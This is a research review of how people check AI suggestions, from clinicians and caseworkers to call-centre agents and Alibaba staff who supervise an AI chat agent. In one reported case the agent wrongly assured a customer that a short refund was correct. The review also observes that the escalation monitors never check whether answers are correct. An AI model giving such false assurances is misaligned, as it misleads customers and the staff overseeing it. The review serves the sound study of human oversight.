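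One study gives a much lower figure, mainly because it counts differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their minds. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, an expert abandoned a right judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right and cases in which the expert was wrong from the start, so the 7% is not error pass-through and can't be compared with the physicians' 67%. The experts had also made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, which gave them a position to defend. Even so, their changes of mind did more harm than good, since only 29 corrected a mistake.

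### When there is somebody on the line

Most of these experiments used written cases, without the person seeking help present. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to a live call. In this study, 13 family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened in and showed the doctor likely diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant also ran, but the doctor didn't see its output.

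The researchers chose difficult cases rather than planting errors, and the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. The doctors' own first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. With so few consultations, the difference could be due to chance.

The 40% shows how often doctors made the AI's mistake without having seen it. The best estimate here is that seeing the suggestion added about 17 points, whereas counting only how often staff agree with wrong suggestions would attribute all 57% to overreliance. Shared mistakes also limit how much a human check can catch. On these difficult cases the doctor and the assistant often made the same mistake, although Shi and colleagues found that people and AI often err on different questions.

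Overall, the assistant still helped more than it harmed. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues found that the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in about 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without. Consultations with the assistant took 11% longer, or about 35 seconds, whereas the caseworkers' answering times hardly changed. One likely reason is that the assistant also suggested questions for the doctor to ask, which patients needed time to answer.

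As with the caseworkers, the benefit came from the difficult cases. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 in the easiest. Cusacovich and colleagues also graded difficulty by how doctors had done without the assistant, so chance exaggerates this contrast too. The doctors had no reference works to consult, which makes the assistant look more useful, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes it. Still, two experiments in different jobs, one with errors that the researchers chose and one with errors that arose naturally, found that AI helps most on cases staff know least about and can do harm on cases they would have handled correctly alone.

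A simulated patient doesn't get impatient or hang up, and nothing bad happens to her if the doctor is wrong. This could bias the results in either direction, because staff might check more carefully for a real customer or have less attention left for checking. Multiple-choice questions probably make errors easier to catch, because the right answer is always on the screen next to the wrong suggestion, while an adviser on a call may see only the suggestion. On the other hand, the caseworkers couldn't ask the client anything or open the manual.

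In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave up right judgements for wrong ones about as often as those with more time, roughly 7% of the time in both cases. But when they did so under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Few experts changed their minds in this way, so the comparison rests on a small number of cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. An adviser who doubts a suggestion during a call may have to put the customer on hold and search a thousand-page manual, while reading the suggestion out takes a few seconds.

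## Experiments on helping staff to check better

An adviser on a call has perhaps ten seconds to judge a suggestion before the customer notices the silence. A remedy for overreliance therefore has to fit within those seconds or take place before the call starts.

### Quoted sources

A quotation or link lets the adviser compare the answer with its source. It might also reduce underreliance, because an adviser who can verify a correct answer has less reason to reject it. In March 2026, Gosciak and colleagues were still studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

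The best test so far is a general laboratory study with members of the public. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. Participants saw a right or wrong answer from a fictional AI, sometimes with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

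| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by six. But explanations, which live assistants usually give in a few sentences, made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong. When people saw both an explanation and links, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

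People clicked a link in about a quarter of the cases that offered one. Adding links to a bare answer lengthened the average task by 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. If all the extra time came from people who clicked, they spent about 40 seconds more on a right answer and over a minute and a half more on a wrong one. The longer check would use up most of the two-minute hold that benefits staff described to Nava PBC. Nava's short quotations appear on the screen without a click, so an adviser could see within ten seconds that a passage is about the wrong tax credit.

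Even when the AI's answer was wrong, the links in the experiment also led mostly to accurate pages, so anyone who read them could see that they contradicted the answer. A quotation from an outdated manual page would not reveal the error in this way.

Sources can also make people too confident. When the bare answer was wrong, participants rated their confidence at 4.9 out of 7 without links and 5.4 with them, even though two thirds of those with links ended up wrong. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust any more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some of them must have looked at the citations.

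Some errors come from an assumption that no quotation would reveal, such as that the student asking about SNAP has no children. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried several ways of displaying the work of an AI agent that browses the web. Among three kinds of summary, people found the most errors with a specification of the task, fewer with citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A line such as "assumes no dependent children" might be more useful on a call, because the adviser can read it in a few seconds and ask the customer.

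### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score, or a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but", is quicker to read than a source and should direct the adviser's attention to the suggestions most likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier studies that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately. Gosciak and colleagues add that scores may not improve accuracy when people and the AI make similar mistakes. An adviser who doubts a low-scoring suggestion may then work out the same wrong answer herself.

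The benefit of marking doubtful suggestions depends heavily on the quality of the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and the tool marks 150 as doubtful, including 60 of the wrong ones. An adviser who checks every marked suggestion makes 90 needless checks, and 40 wrong suggestions still reach her unmarked. If she used to catch half of all errors, and now catches every marked error but trusts all unmarked suggestions, she catches only 60 errors instead of 50. Reading a mark takes a second, but checking the suggestion may mean putting the customer on hold or promising to ring back.

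A standing warning that AI can make mistakes takes none of advisers' time, but it can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones because it looks the same beside both. Gosciak and colleagues found only limited evidence in earlier research that warnings work, and they caution that warnings could reduce trust in accurate suggestions. In their own experiment, underreliance was the main problem with the best chatbots, so warnings on similarly accurate tools could do more harm than good.

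### Answering before the AI does

Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a general laboratory experiment with 199 people. Participants had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

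Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn, as it may have done with the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data. On a call, a forced wait adds to the silence. Answering first takes only a few seconds if the adviser already has an answer in mind. Wrong suggestions did the Los Angeles caseworkers most harm on questions of this kind. If the adviser has no idea, she has to guess and then wait longer for the help she needs. An employer could therefore ask staff to answer first only on topics they know well.

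### Training and planted errors

Training takes no time during the call. An adviser who knows which questions a tool tends to fail on can focus on checking its answers to those. Gosciak and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI tool improved people's accuracy only if they accurately understood how well it performed.

Reviewers themselves want to know an AI's strengths and weaknesses. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as using knowledge of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find answers it had marked too generously. The workshops didn't measure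 whether this knowledge helps reviewers catch more errors.

The trial in Pakistan showed that a general course on AI is not enough, although the trial had no untrained group and so can't rule out that the course helped somewhat. Advisers could instead study real mistakes made by the tool they use, such as mixing up two tax credits. The examples would need updating whenever the developer changed the model or the manuals.

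Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors, which would make mistakes common enough to keep advisers looking for them. An adviser who looks up 20 answers a day with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time gets about one wrong answer in a five-day week. Planting one error a day would raise that to about six.

Planted errors would also let the employer measure error pass-through in daily work, because the employer knows where they are. If an adviser catches 14 out of 20, her estimated pass-through is 30%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points, which is too imprecise for judging one person. With 200 planted errors across a team, the margin of error shrinks to about six points. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

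In written chat, the software could block a planted error when the adviser presses "send" and tell her it was a test. On the phone, it can't stop her from reading the error aloud. An employer could test advisers on recorded calls instead, but they would probably catch more errors than in live work because no customer is waiting. Frequent planted errors might also make advisers trust the tool less, as Bainbridge warned.

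### When the AI checks the person

With the reversed design, the person doesn't have to find the flaw in a fluent answer. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an example from Penda Health. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician there, thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

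Korom and colleagues studied the tool in 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the AI ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers knew which ones these clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

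After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Many errors remained. The study's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

The physicians judged what clinicians wrote, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

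It is unclear whether patients got better faster with the AI tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of almost the same tool with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. An expert panel rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures.

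Clinicians didn't act on the alerts at first. Early in the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the rate was similar whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda found that the system was often too slow, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also stopped the AI from asking for tests that Penda's clinics didn't offer. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, partly so that they would type their notes before the patient moved on. Managers told each clinician how often she left red alerts unresolved and how she ranked among her peers.

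The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% for the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13%. The changes came too close together to show which mattered most. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved for a while and then slipped back.

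Ranking staff by unresolved alerts encourages them to follow the AI even when it is wrong. In the later trial, which had no such incentives, the expert panel rated 42 of 1,000 outputs behind red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

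A green tick can also give false reassurance. Korom and colleagues report treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. For the choice of tests, error rates were about 30% whether the colour was red, yellow or green.

The alerts may take time to resolve. The median visit in the 2025 study lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, but in the later trial it lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

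On a phone helpline, a similar tool would listen to the call and alert the adviser when she contradicts the manual. Even if the alert came within three seconds, she would already have said the wrong thing, but she could still correct herself before the customer acted on it. The design suits written chat better, because the AI can check her message before she sends it. In both settings, the adviser has to come up with her own answer first. On questions as hard as those in the Los Angeles test, where caseworkers without help got about half wrong, the AI would have to interrupt roughly every other answer, and the adviser would again have to decide whether to believe it.

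## Field experiments with suggested replies in live customer chats

Of the experiments described so far, only the Penda trials involved real customers. Three companies have introduced suggested replies into written chats in ways that let researchers compare agents with and without them. All three companies rely on the adviser check. The researchers measured how fast agents worked, how customers felt and, in two of the studies, whether customers' problems were resolved. None of the studies compared the agents' answers with the correct ones.

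### More problems solved per hour at a software firm

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied agents who help small US businesses with the firm's software, often with payroll or tax. Most work in the Philippines. A chat takes about 40 minutes on average, and agents use most of that time to diagnose the problem. The tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The tool's developer trained the model further on the firm's past chats, labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by the best agents got extra weight. Besides suggesting replies, the tool linked to the firm's technical documents. It offered nothing on topics with too few past chats to learn from, and 30% to 40% of chats typically had no suggestions.

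Access was random only in a pilot with about 50 agents. For everyone else, managers chose who got the tool and when, with most of the rollout between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The developer had only two trainers and the firm had a limited budget, so members of the same team started months apart. This let the researchers compare how an agent's results changed when she got the tool with how results changed over the same period among agents without it. Their data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool.

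Agents solved 15% more problems an hour with the tool, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. (The 14% figure that is also cited comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper.) Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled about 15% more of them an hour, partly by running more at once. The share of chats that ended with a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction stayed flat.

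Managers may have given the tool to stronger agents first. Agents who later got it were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 among those who never did. Comparing each agent with her own past accounts for lasting differences like this, but not for managers picking people who were about to improve. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the date when the first person on an agent's team got the tool, which doesn't depend on how her manager rated her. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 extra problems an hour, so managers' choices probably don't explain the result.

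The gains went mainly to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 solved problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Software outages provide some evidence of how much of this improvement agents could sustain without the tool.

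Among the most skilled agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the suggested replies may distract these agents, or tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of working out a better one. Pay may add to the temptation, since managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay.

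Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, by copying them or typing something very similar. The fifth of agents who followed them most in their first month became almost 25% more productive, compared with 10% for the fifth who followed them least. This doesn't prove that following more suggestions would help everyone, because the agents who followed them most may have had the most to gain.

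Agents followed more suggestions as the months passed. Those with over a year's experience began by following 30% of suggestions and those with under three months 37%, but the two groups followed them at the same rate after five months. The most skilled agents increased their use as fast as everyone else, although their work got slightly worse on some measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a possible sign that some agents rely on the tool too much. It could also mean that the agents valued having less to type.

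### Warmer customers at a meal-delivery company

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard ran a field experiment at a company that delivers meals by subscription. It covered 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations in a year, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Starting on 18 January 2021, the company gave agents the tool on many different dates and told each agent only the day before. Zhang and Narayandas report in *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* that an agent's experience, speed and workload did not predict when she got the tool. This makes the comparison fairer than the one at the software firm, although it covered far fewer agents.

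Agents with the tool replied 22% faster and sent more messages. Software scored the mood of each customer's first and last messages on a scale with a maximum of 2. Adjusted for mood at the start of the conversation, customers' mood at the end was about 0.45 points higher with the tool. Other ways of averaging across the starting dates gave 0.42 and 0.28, so the improvement is more certain than its size.

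Newer agents again gained more. The researchers' model implies that an agent with no experience would reply about 70% faster with the tool, but this is an extrapolation. A simpler comparison splits the agents at the median of 190 days in the job. Customers' mood improved by 0.48 points for the newer half and 0.29 points for the more experienced half, though the second figure could be due to chance.

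To find out why customers became happier, Zhang and Narayandas had a language model label agents' messages by whether they showed empathy, gave information or offered a solution. Controlling for these labels removed about two thirds of the tool's effect on customers' mood for most types of request. Empathy was about five times as strongly linked to mood as solutions were. The labels don't cover whether the information or solution was correct, so a kind message would get the same labels whether its answer was right or wrong.

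When customers complained repeatedly about the same thing, agents with the tool replied faster but rarely had more to offer. One customer kept getting the wrong deliveries. The AI traced the problem to a new fulfilment centre and the agent offered credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". According to Harvard's summary, customers' mood barely improved in such cases. The results in the appendices are more favourable, with an improvement of about 0.26 points for repeat complaints and 0.41 for requests to cancel a subscription, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

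The tool could backfire when a customer came to the agent from a chatbot that had failed to understand her. If the agent then answered very quickly, the customer suspected that she was still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved customers' mood in these conversations, so agents may be able to spend a few extra seconds checking the suggestion without losing customers' goodwill.

Agents were also about two percentage points less likely to use suggestions after a chatbot failure. They may have lost faith in the AI or guessed that the customer had, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Use rose over the day, by about half a percentage point for every ten conversations an agent had already handled. Zhang and Narayandas suspect tiredness. If they are right, agents rely on the tool more as they become less able to check it, though the effect is small.

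Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, found that the tool improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. They argue that using the tool made work without it feel harder by comparison.

### Access and use at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three experiments, which took place on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. A chatbot first handles customers' enquiries about refunds, exchanges and deliveries, and passes those it can't resolve to human agents. In January 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an AI assistant for four weeks, while another 3,045 worked without it. The agents had all been in the job for less than a year, with an average of about four months.

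These chats last about eight minutes, much less than those at the software firm, and an agent typically has two or three open at once. Early in the chat, the assistant shows one line that diagnoses the problem and another that proposes a solution. For example, it might identify a question about the status of an exchange and offer to speed it up. The agent can send the text with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

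Agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats. About 18% of the agents never used one, while 6% used one in every chat. The 21.5% isn't comparable with the 38% at the software firm, which is a share of suggestions, not chats.

Because many agents with access hardly used the assistant, Ni and colleagues estimated two effects. The effect of access compares all agents who had the assistant, whether or not they used it, with all those who didn't have it. An employer can use this estimate to judge what to expect from switching the tool on. The effect of use is the change in outcomes when agents go from using suggestions in none of the day's chats to using them in all, and it applies to agents who use suggestions when they are available.

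| Outcome | Before the trial | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 475 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Average customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 39% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The researchers couldn't measure the effect of using suggestions by comparing chats with and without them, because agents chose when to use them. Agents with poor ratings, for example, used the assistant more, so this comparison would make it look worse than it is. Assigning access at random avoids this problem. Access raised ratings by 0.042 points and, on days with ratings, raised use by 22.8 percentage points. If the whole improvement came from use, full use raises ratings by 0.042 divided by 0.228, or 0.184 points.

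The figures in the last column assume that a suggestion has an effect only if the agent uses it. An agent who reads the suggested diagnosis and then types her own reply counts as not having used it, even if it changed her mind. Ni and colleagues found no clear effects among agents who never used a suggestion, which supports the assumption for those agents. But agents who sent some suggestions may also have learned from others that they only read, which would make the figures in the last column too high. The effects of access don't depend on this assumption.

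The assistant also led customers to send shorter messages, fewer pictures and more brief replies such as "yes" or "okay". Perhaps they had less to explain because the diagnosis was right. But a customer who only has to confirm a diagnosis may not mention a detail that would have shown it was wrong.

### The decline among the best agents

Ni and colleagues split the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and cut them by 0.28 in the highest. The rate of repeat contacts within three days also rose by 0.9 percentage points in the highest fifth, with no clear change in the other groups.

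The proposed explanation is that the assistant disrupted the way top agents juggle several chats. Use of the assistant increased the time these agents spent away from a given chat by an estimated 27%, though the evidence for this is weak. The increase came after the opening stage, when the assistant no longer had anything to suggest. About half of the time, the agent had gone to the opening stage of another customer's chat. Top agents' replies became 9% slower overall and 19% slower in the closing stage. Use of the assistant also raised repeat contacts within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points, but later repeat contacts hardly changed. It therefore seems more likely that customers came back because their agent was away than because they had discovered a wrong answer.

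Ni and colleagues found little support for four other explanations. Top agents got suggestions that matched the customer's problem about as often as other agents did. They used the assistant in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for agents in the lowest fifth, so heavy reliance is unlikely to be the cause. They didn't take longer to decide whether to use a suggestion, and they didn't have more chats open than top agents without the assistant. The researchers say the evidence is consistent with disruption but doesn't prove it.

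Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. An agent whose ratings were unusually high for four weeks was probably a little lucky, and her ratings would tend to fall afterwards even without AI. Each agent had only about 37 ratings in that period, so luck could easily shift her average by 0.3 points. Comparing top agents with and without the assistant would remove this effect. But judging by the paper's tables, the statistical model seems to adjust for changes over time that all agents share, not for separate changes within each fifth of agents.

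Some of the decline in ratings among the top fifth of agents, and some of the gain among the lowest fifth, may have nothing to do with AI. With the assistant, the top fifth's ratings fell by 0.16, from 4.01 to 3.85. For the true effect to be −0.28, their ratings would have had to rise by about 0.12 without it, when they should have fallen as the agents' luck ran out. The lowest fifth's ratings rose by 0.80 with the assistant, almost exactly the estimated effect, even though unlucky agents would have recovered somewhat anyway. The slower replies could also partly reflect this return toward the average, because agents who spend less time away from a chat tend to get better ratings.

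Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean at the software firm. Agents at all skill levels solved more problems per hour after they got the tool, which luck alone would not produce. That check doesn't cover solution rates and satisfaction, where the best agents did worse. Two large studies thus suggest that the best agents' work suffered somewhat, but neither shows how much of the decline the AI caused. The overall Alibaba results don't have this problem, because they compare two randomly chosen groups.

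### Why better ratings need not mean better answers

At Alibaba, customers were happier but about as likely to come back with the same problem. The experiment covered millions of chats, enough to narrow the plausible effect of access to the assistant on repeat contacts to between about 0.4 percentage points lower and 0.4 higher. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's procedures fix what an agent may offer, and the assistant didn't change them. It could help agents find the permitted solution sooner and put it more pleasantly, but customers still couldn't get a refund if the rules didn't allow one.

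Customers rate how the conversation felt, usually before they can find out whether the answer was right. If an adviser kindly told the student who rang about SNAP, within a minute, that students can't get it, and overlooked the exemption for her small child, she might still give five stars. At Alibaba, customers rated only about 15% of chats, though this share was the same with and without the assistant.

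Repeat contact is a harder test, but it does not measure accuracy. The student has no reason to ring again, so her call would count as solved. A shopper who got correct information about a slow refund might come back twice to ask where the money is. A tool could therefore mislead more customers without any visible rise in repeat contacts. For example, if a quarter of misled customers came back within three days (an invented figure), 16 more wrong answers per 1,000 chats would raise repeat contacts by only 0.4 percentage points.

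The same caution applies to the software firm's solution rate. The firm's tool was also trained on chats labelled by solution and speed, so it was likely to do well on those measures in particular. When agents had the tool, customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often. That makes the job more pleasant and may reflect better service. But customers also provide a check on answers by challenging them, and fluent replies may make them less likely to do so.

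One comparison in the Alibaba data comes closer to measuring error pass-through. Agents record the type of problem at the end of each chat, and Ni and colleagues used keywords to identify the type the assistant had suggested. Agents used the suggestion in 22.8% of chats when the two types matched and in 19.1% when they didn't. If every mismatch were an error, pass-through would be at most about 19%, far below the 67% for the physicians who edited drafts. But the Alibaba agents also ignored 77% of the suggestions that matched. Most wrong suggestions went unused because agents seldom used any suggestions, and only the gap of less than four percentage points suggests that agents could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

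Even that gap is hard to interpret. Some mismatches aren't errors, because vague suggestions such as an offer of help often counted as mismatches. The assistant can also correctly recognise a question about a refund, which counts as a match, and then propose the wrong remedy. And the agent may have recorded the wrong type because the assistant suggested it.

When agents used a suggestion, they sent it unedited about four times out of five. They took six to eight seconds on average to decide, which is enough time to read two lines and compare them with the customer's latest message, but hardly enough to look up a rule. In a survey five months later, 67% of agents said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy. According to the logs, however, they used it slightly less when they had more chats open, so their own accounts may not reliably show when they rely on it.

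Specialists could have measured accuracy directly without reviewing millions of chats. They could have read 1,000 randomly chosen chats from each group, without knowing which agents had the assistant, and judged whether the customer got a correct answer. If about 10% of answers were wrong, the estimated difference between the groups would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points. Korom and colleagues had physicians do this kind of review at Penda, and answers about a shopping site's refund rules are probably easier to judge than diagnoses.

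### What has changed since these trials

The software firm's results come from a tool that predates ChatGPT. That tool needed many past chats on a topic before it could suggest anything. A current model with retrieval-augmented generation can help with more questions, because it can answer from a manual even when nobody has asked about the topic before. Even the old tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, shortening those chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common topics. A current tool may well raise productivity by more than the 15% measured at the firm, although agents who started later, with an updated version of the old tool, gained no more in their first month than those who started earlier.

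At the meal-delivery company, the developer left the tool unchanged throughout the experiment. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they describe only one system from 2021. The finding about fast replies depends on what customers expect from a chatbot, and those expectations may have changed. The finding about the tool's limits in handling repeat complaints should hold for longer, because better-written messages don't fix problems in a warehouse.

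Alibaba's assistant is newer, but it ran on models from 2023 and did little after the opening of the chat, so its effect on speed is weak evidence of how a tool that drafts every message would affect speed. The assistant had no effect on repeat contacts, and that result depends less on the model, as long as the company's rules still decide what customers can get.

The usage figures are probably the most outdated. Use rose during the studies at both the software firm and Alibaba. Agents ignored most of these tools' suggestions, which kept many errors from customers without agents having to recognise them. If agents accept most of a better tool's suggestions, they will have to spot its errors, although these will be rarer.

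## A field experiment in which staff supervise an AI agent

In May 2024, a few months after the trial of its reply assistant, Alibaba began letting an AI agent talk to some Taobao customers under staff supervision, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, tested this arrangement with 647 workers over 17 days that August. Of these workers, 302 were randomly chosen to supervise the agent in some chats and handle the rest themselves, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment.

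### How the agent and the worker share a chat

A language model first sorts incoming chats. Only 5.8% were suitable for the AI agent, and more than half of the chats it handled were about payments. The agent checks the customer's order and earlier chats to work out the problem, asks questions to narrow it down, and follows Alibaba's standard procedure, which sets out the permitted actions and reply templates.

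Two algorithms monitor the chat, one for frustration in the customer's wording and the other for requests that the agent can't handle. If either detects a high risk, the system hands the chat to the worker. The worker can also follow the agent's chats on a dedicated screen and step in without an alert. The worker then has to finish the chat.

In one chat, a customer had paid 653 for an order but was refunded only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem with it. The customer kept asking about the money until a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid it back.

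The mistake was noticed because the customer refused to accept the answer. Neither algorithm checks whether the agent's answers are correct. A customer who believed the answer would have shown no frustration and asked for nothing new, so only a worker who happened to be reading closely could have caught the error.

### Shorter chats and lower ratings

The AI agent shortened the chats it was eligible for by about 15%, including those that a worker later took over. But customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The reply assistant that Ni and colleagues studied on the same site had raised ratings slightly.

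Wang and colleagues are too confident in concluding that the agent made little difference to whether customers' problems were solved. They base this on the rate of repeat contact within seven days, which did not change significantly. But their estimate is a rise of 2.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2 points. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and unlikely to be due to chance.

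To see where the agent did worse, the researchers divided its chats by how they ended. They paired each chat with one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The two chats in each pair involved similar customers, workers and problems, and the customers' first messages sounded about equally upset and urgent.

| How the AI agent's chat ended | Number of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
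|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished it alone | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 |
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the agent | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* |
| Algorithm flagged frustration | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.52 |

*The difference could be due to chance.

The percentages for chat length differ from those in the paper, which treats changes in the logarithm of chat length as percentage changes. This approximation is accurate only for small changes, so the 48% reduction appears in the paper as 64.6%.

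Workers handled the technical failures well. Customers whose request was beyond the agent ended up as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, although their chats took 21% longer. Workers did much worse with customers whom the algorithm had flagged as frustrated, who gave far lower ratings and came back more often.

However, weighted by the number of chats, less than a fifth of the fall in ratings came from chats flagged for frustration, and about two thirds came from chats that the agent finished alone. The chats it finished alone should have been the easy ones, since neither the algorithms nor the worker had escalated them. Their customers were no more likely to come back, so Wang and colleagues attributed the low ratings to the agent's style of communication. Many customers were dissatisfied without showing it in a way that prompted anyone to take over.

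Workers started only 18% of all escalations, so this form of human oversight depended heavily on software to alert them. They didn't necessarily miss the other 82%, because an algorithm may have acted before they had time to.

### Did workers try less with frustrated customers?

Workers who took over after a frustration alert sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert. The researchers used a language model to rate what the workers wrote. It classified 44% of workers' contributions after frustration alerts as proactive, meaning that the worker took the initiative to explain or follow up, compared with about 57% after other escalations. After frustration alerts, workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but they showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

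Two further measures in the paper are weaker evidence of low effort. Workers replied about one second more slowly after a frustration alert than after a technical one, a difference that could be due to chance. They also accounted for a smaller share of the exchanges with the customer, 43% instead of 65%, but mostly because they joined later. The averages imply that the AI agent had already had roughly seven exchanges with a frustrated customer, compared with three before a technical escalation. Workers may also have asked fewer questions because a customer who has been through seven exchanges has less left to explain, rather than because they made less effort.

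Wang and colleagues argue that workers try less because they arrive too late. By the time the algorithm detects frustration, the customer's mood is already bad, and workers see little chance of improving it. The researchers compare this with learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will matter. Technical alerts and workers' own interventions tend to come earlier, when customers are less upset.
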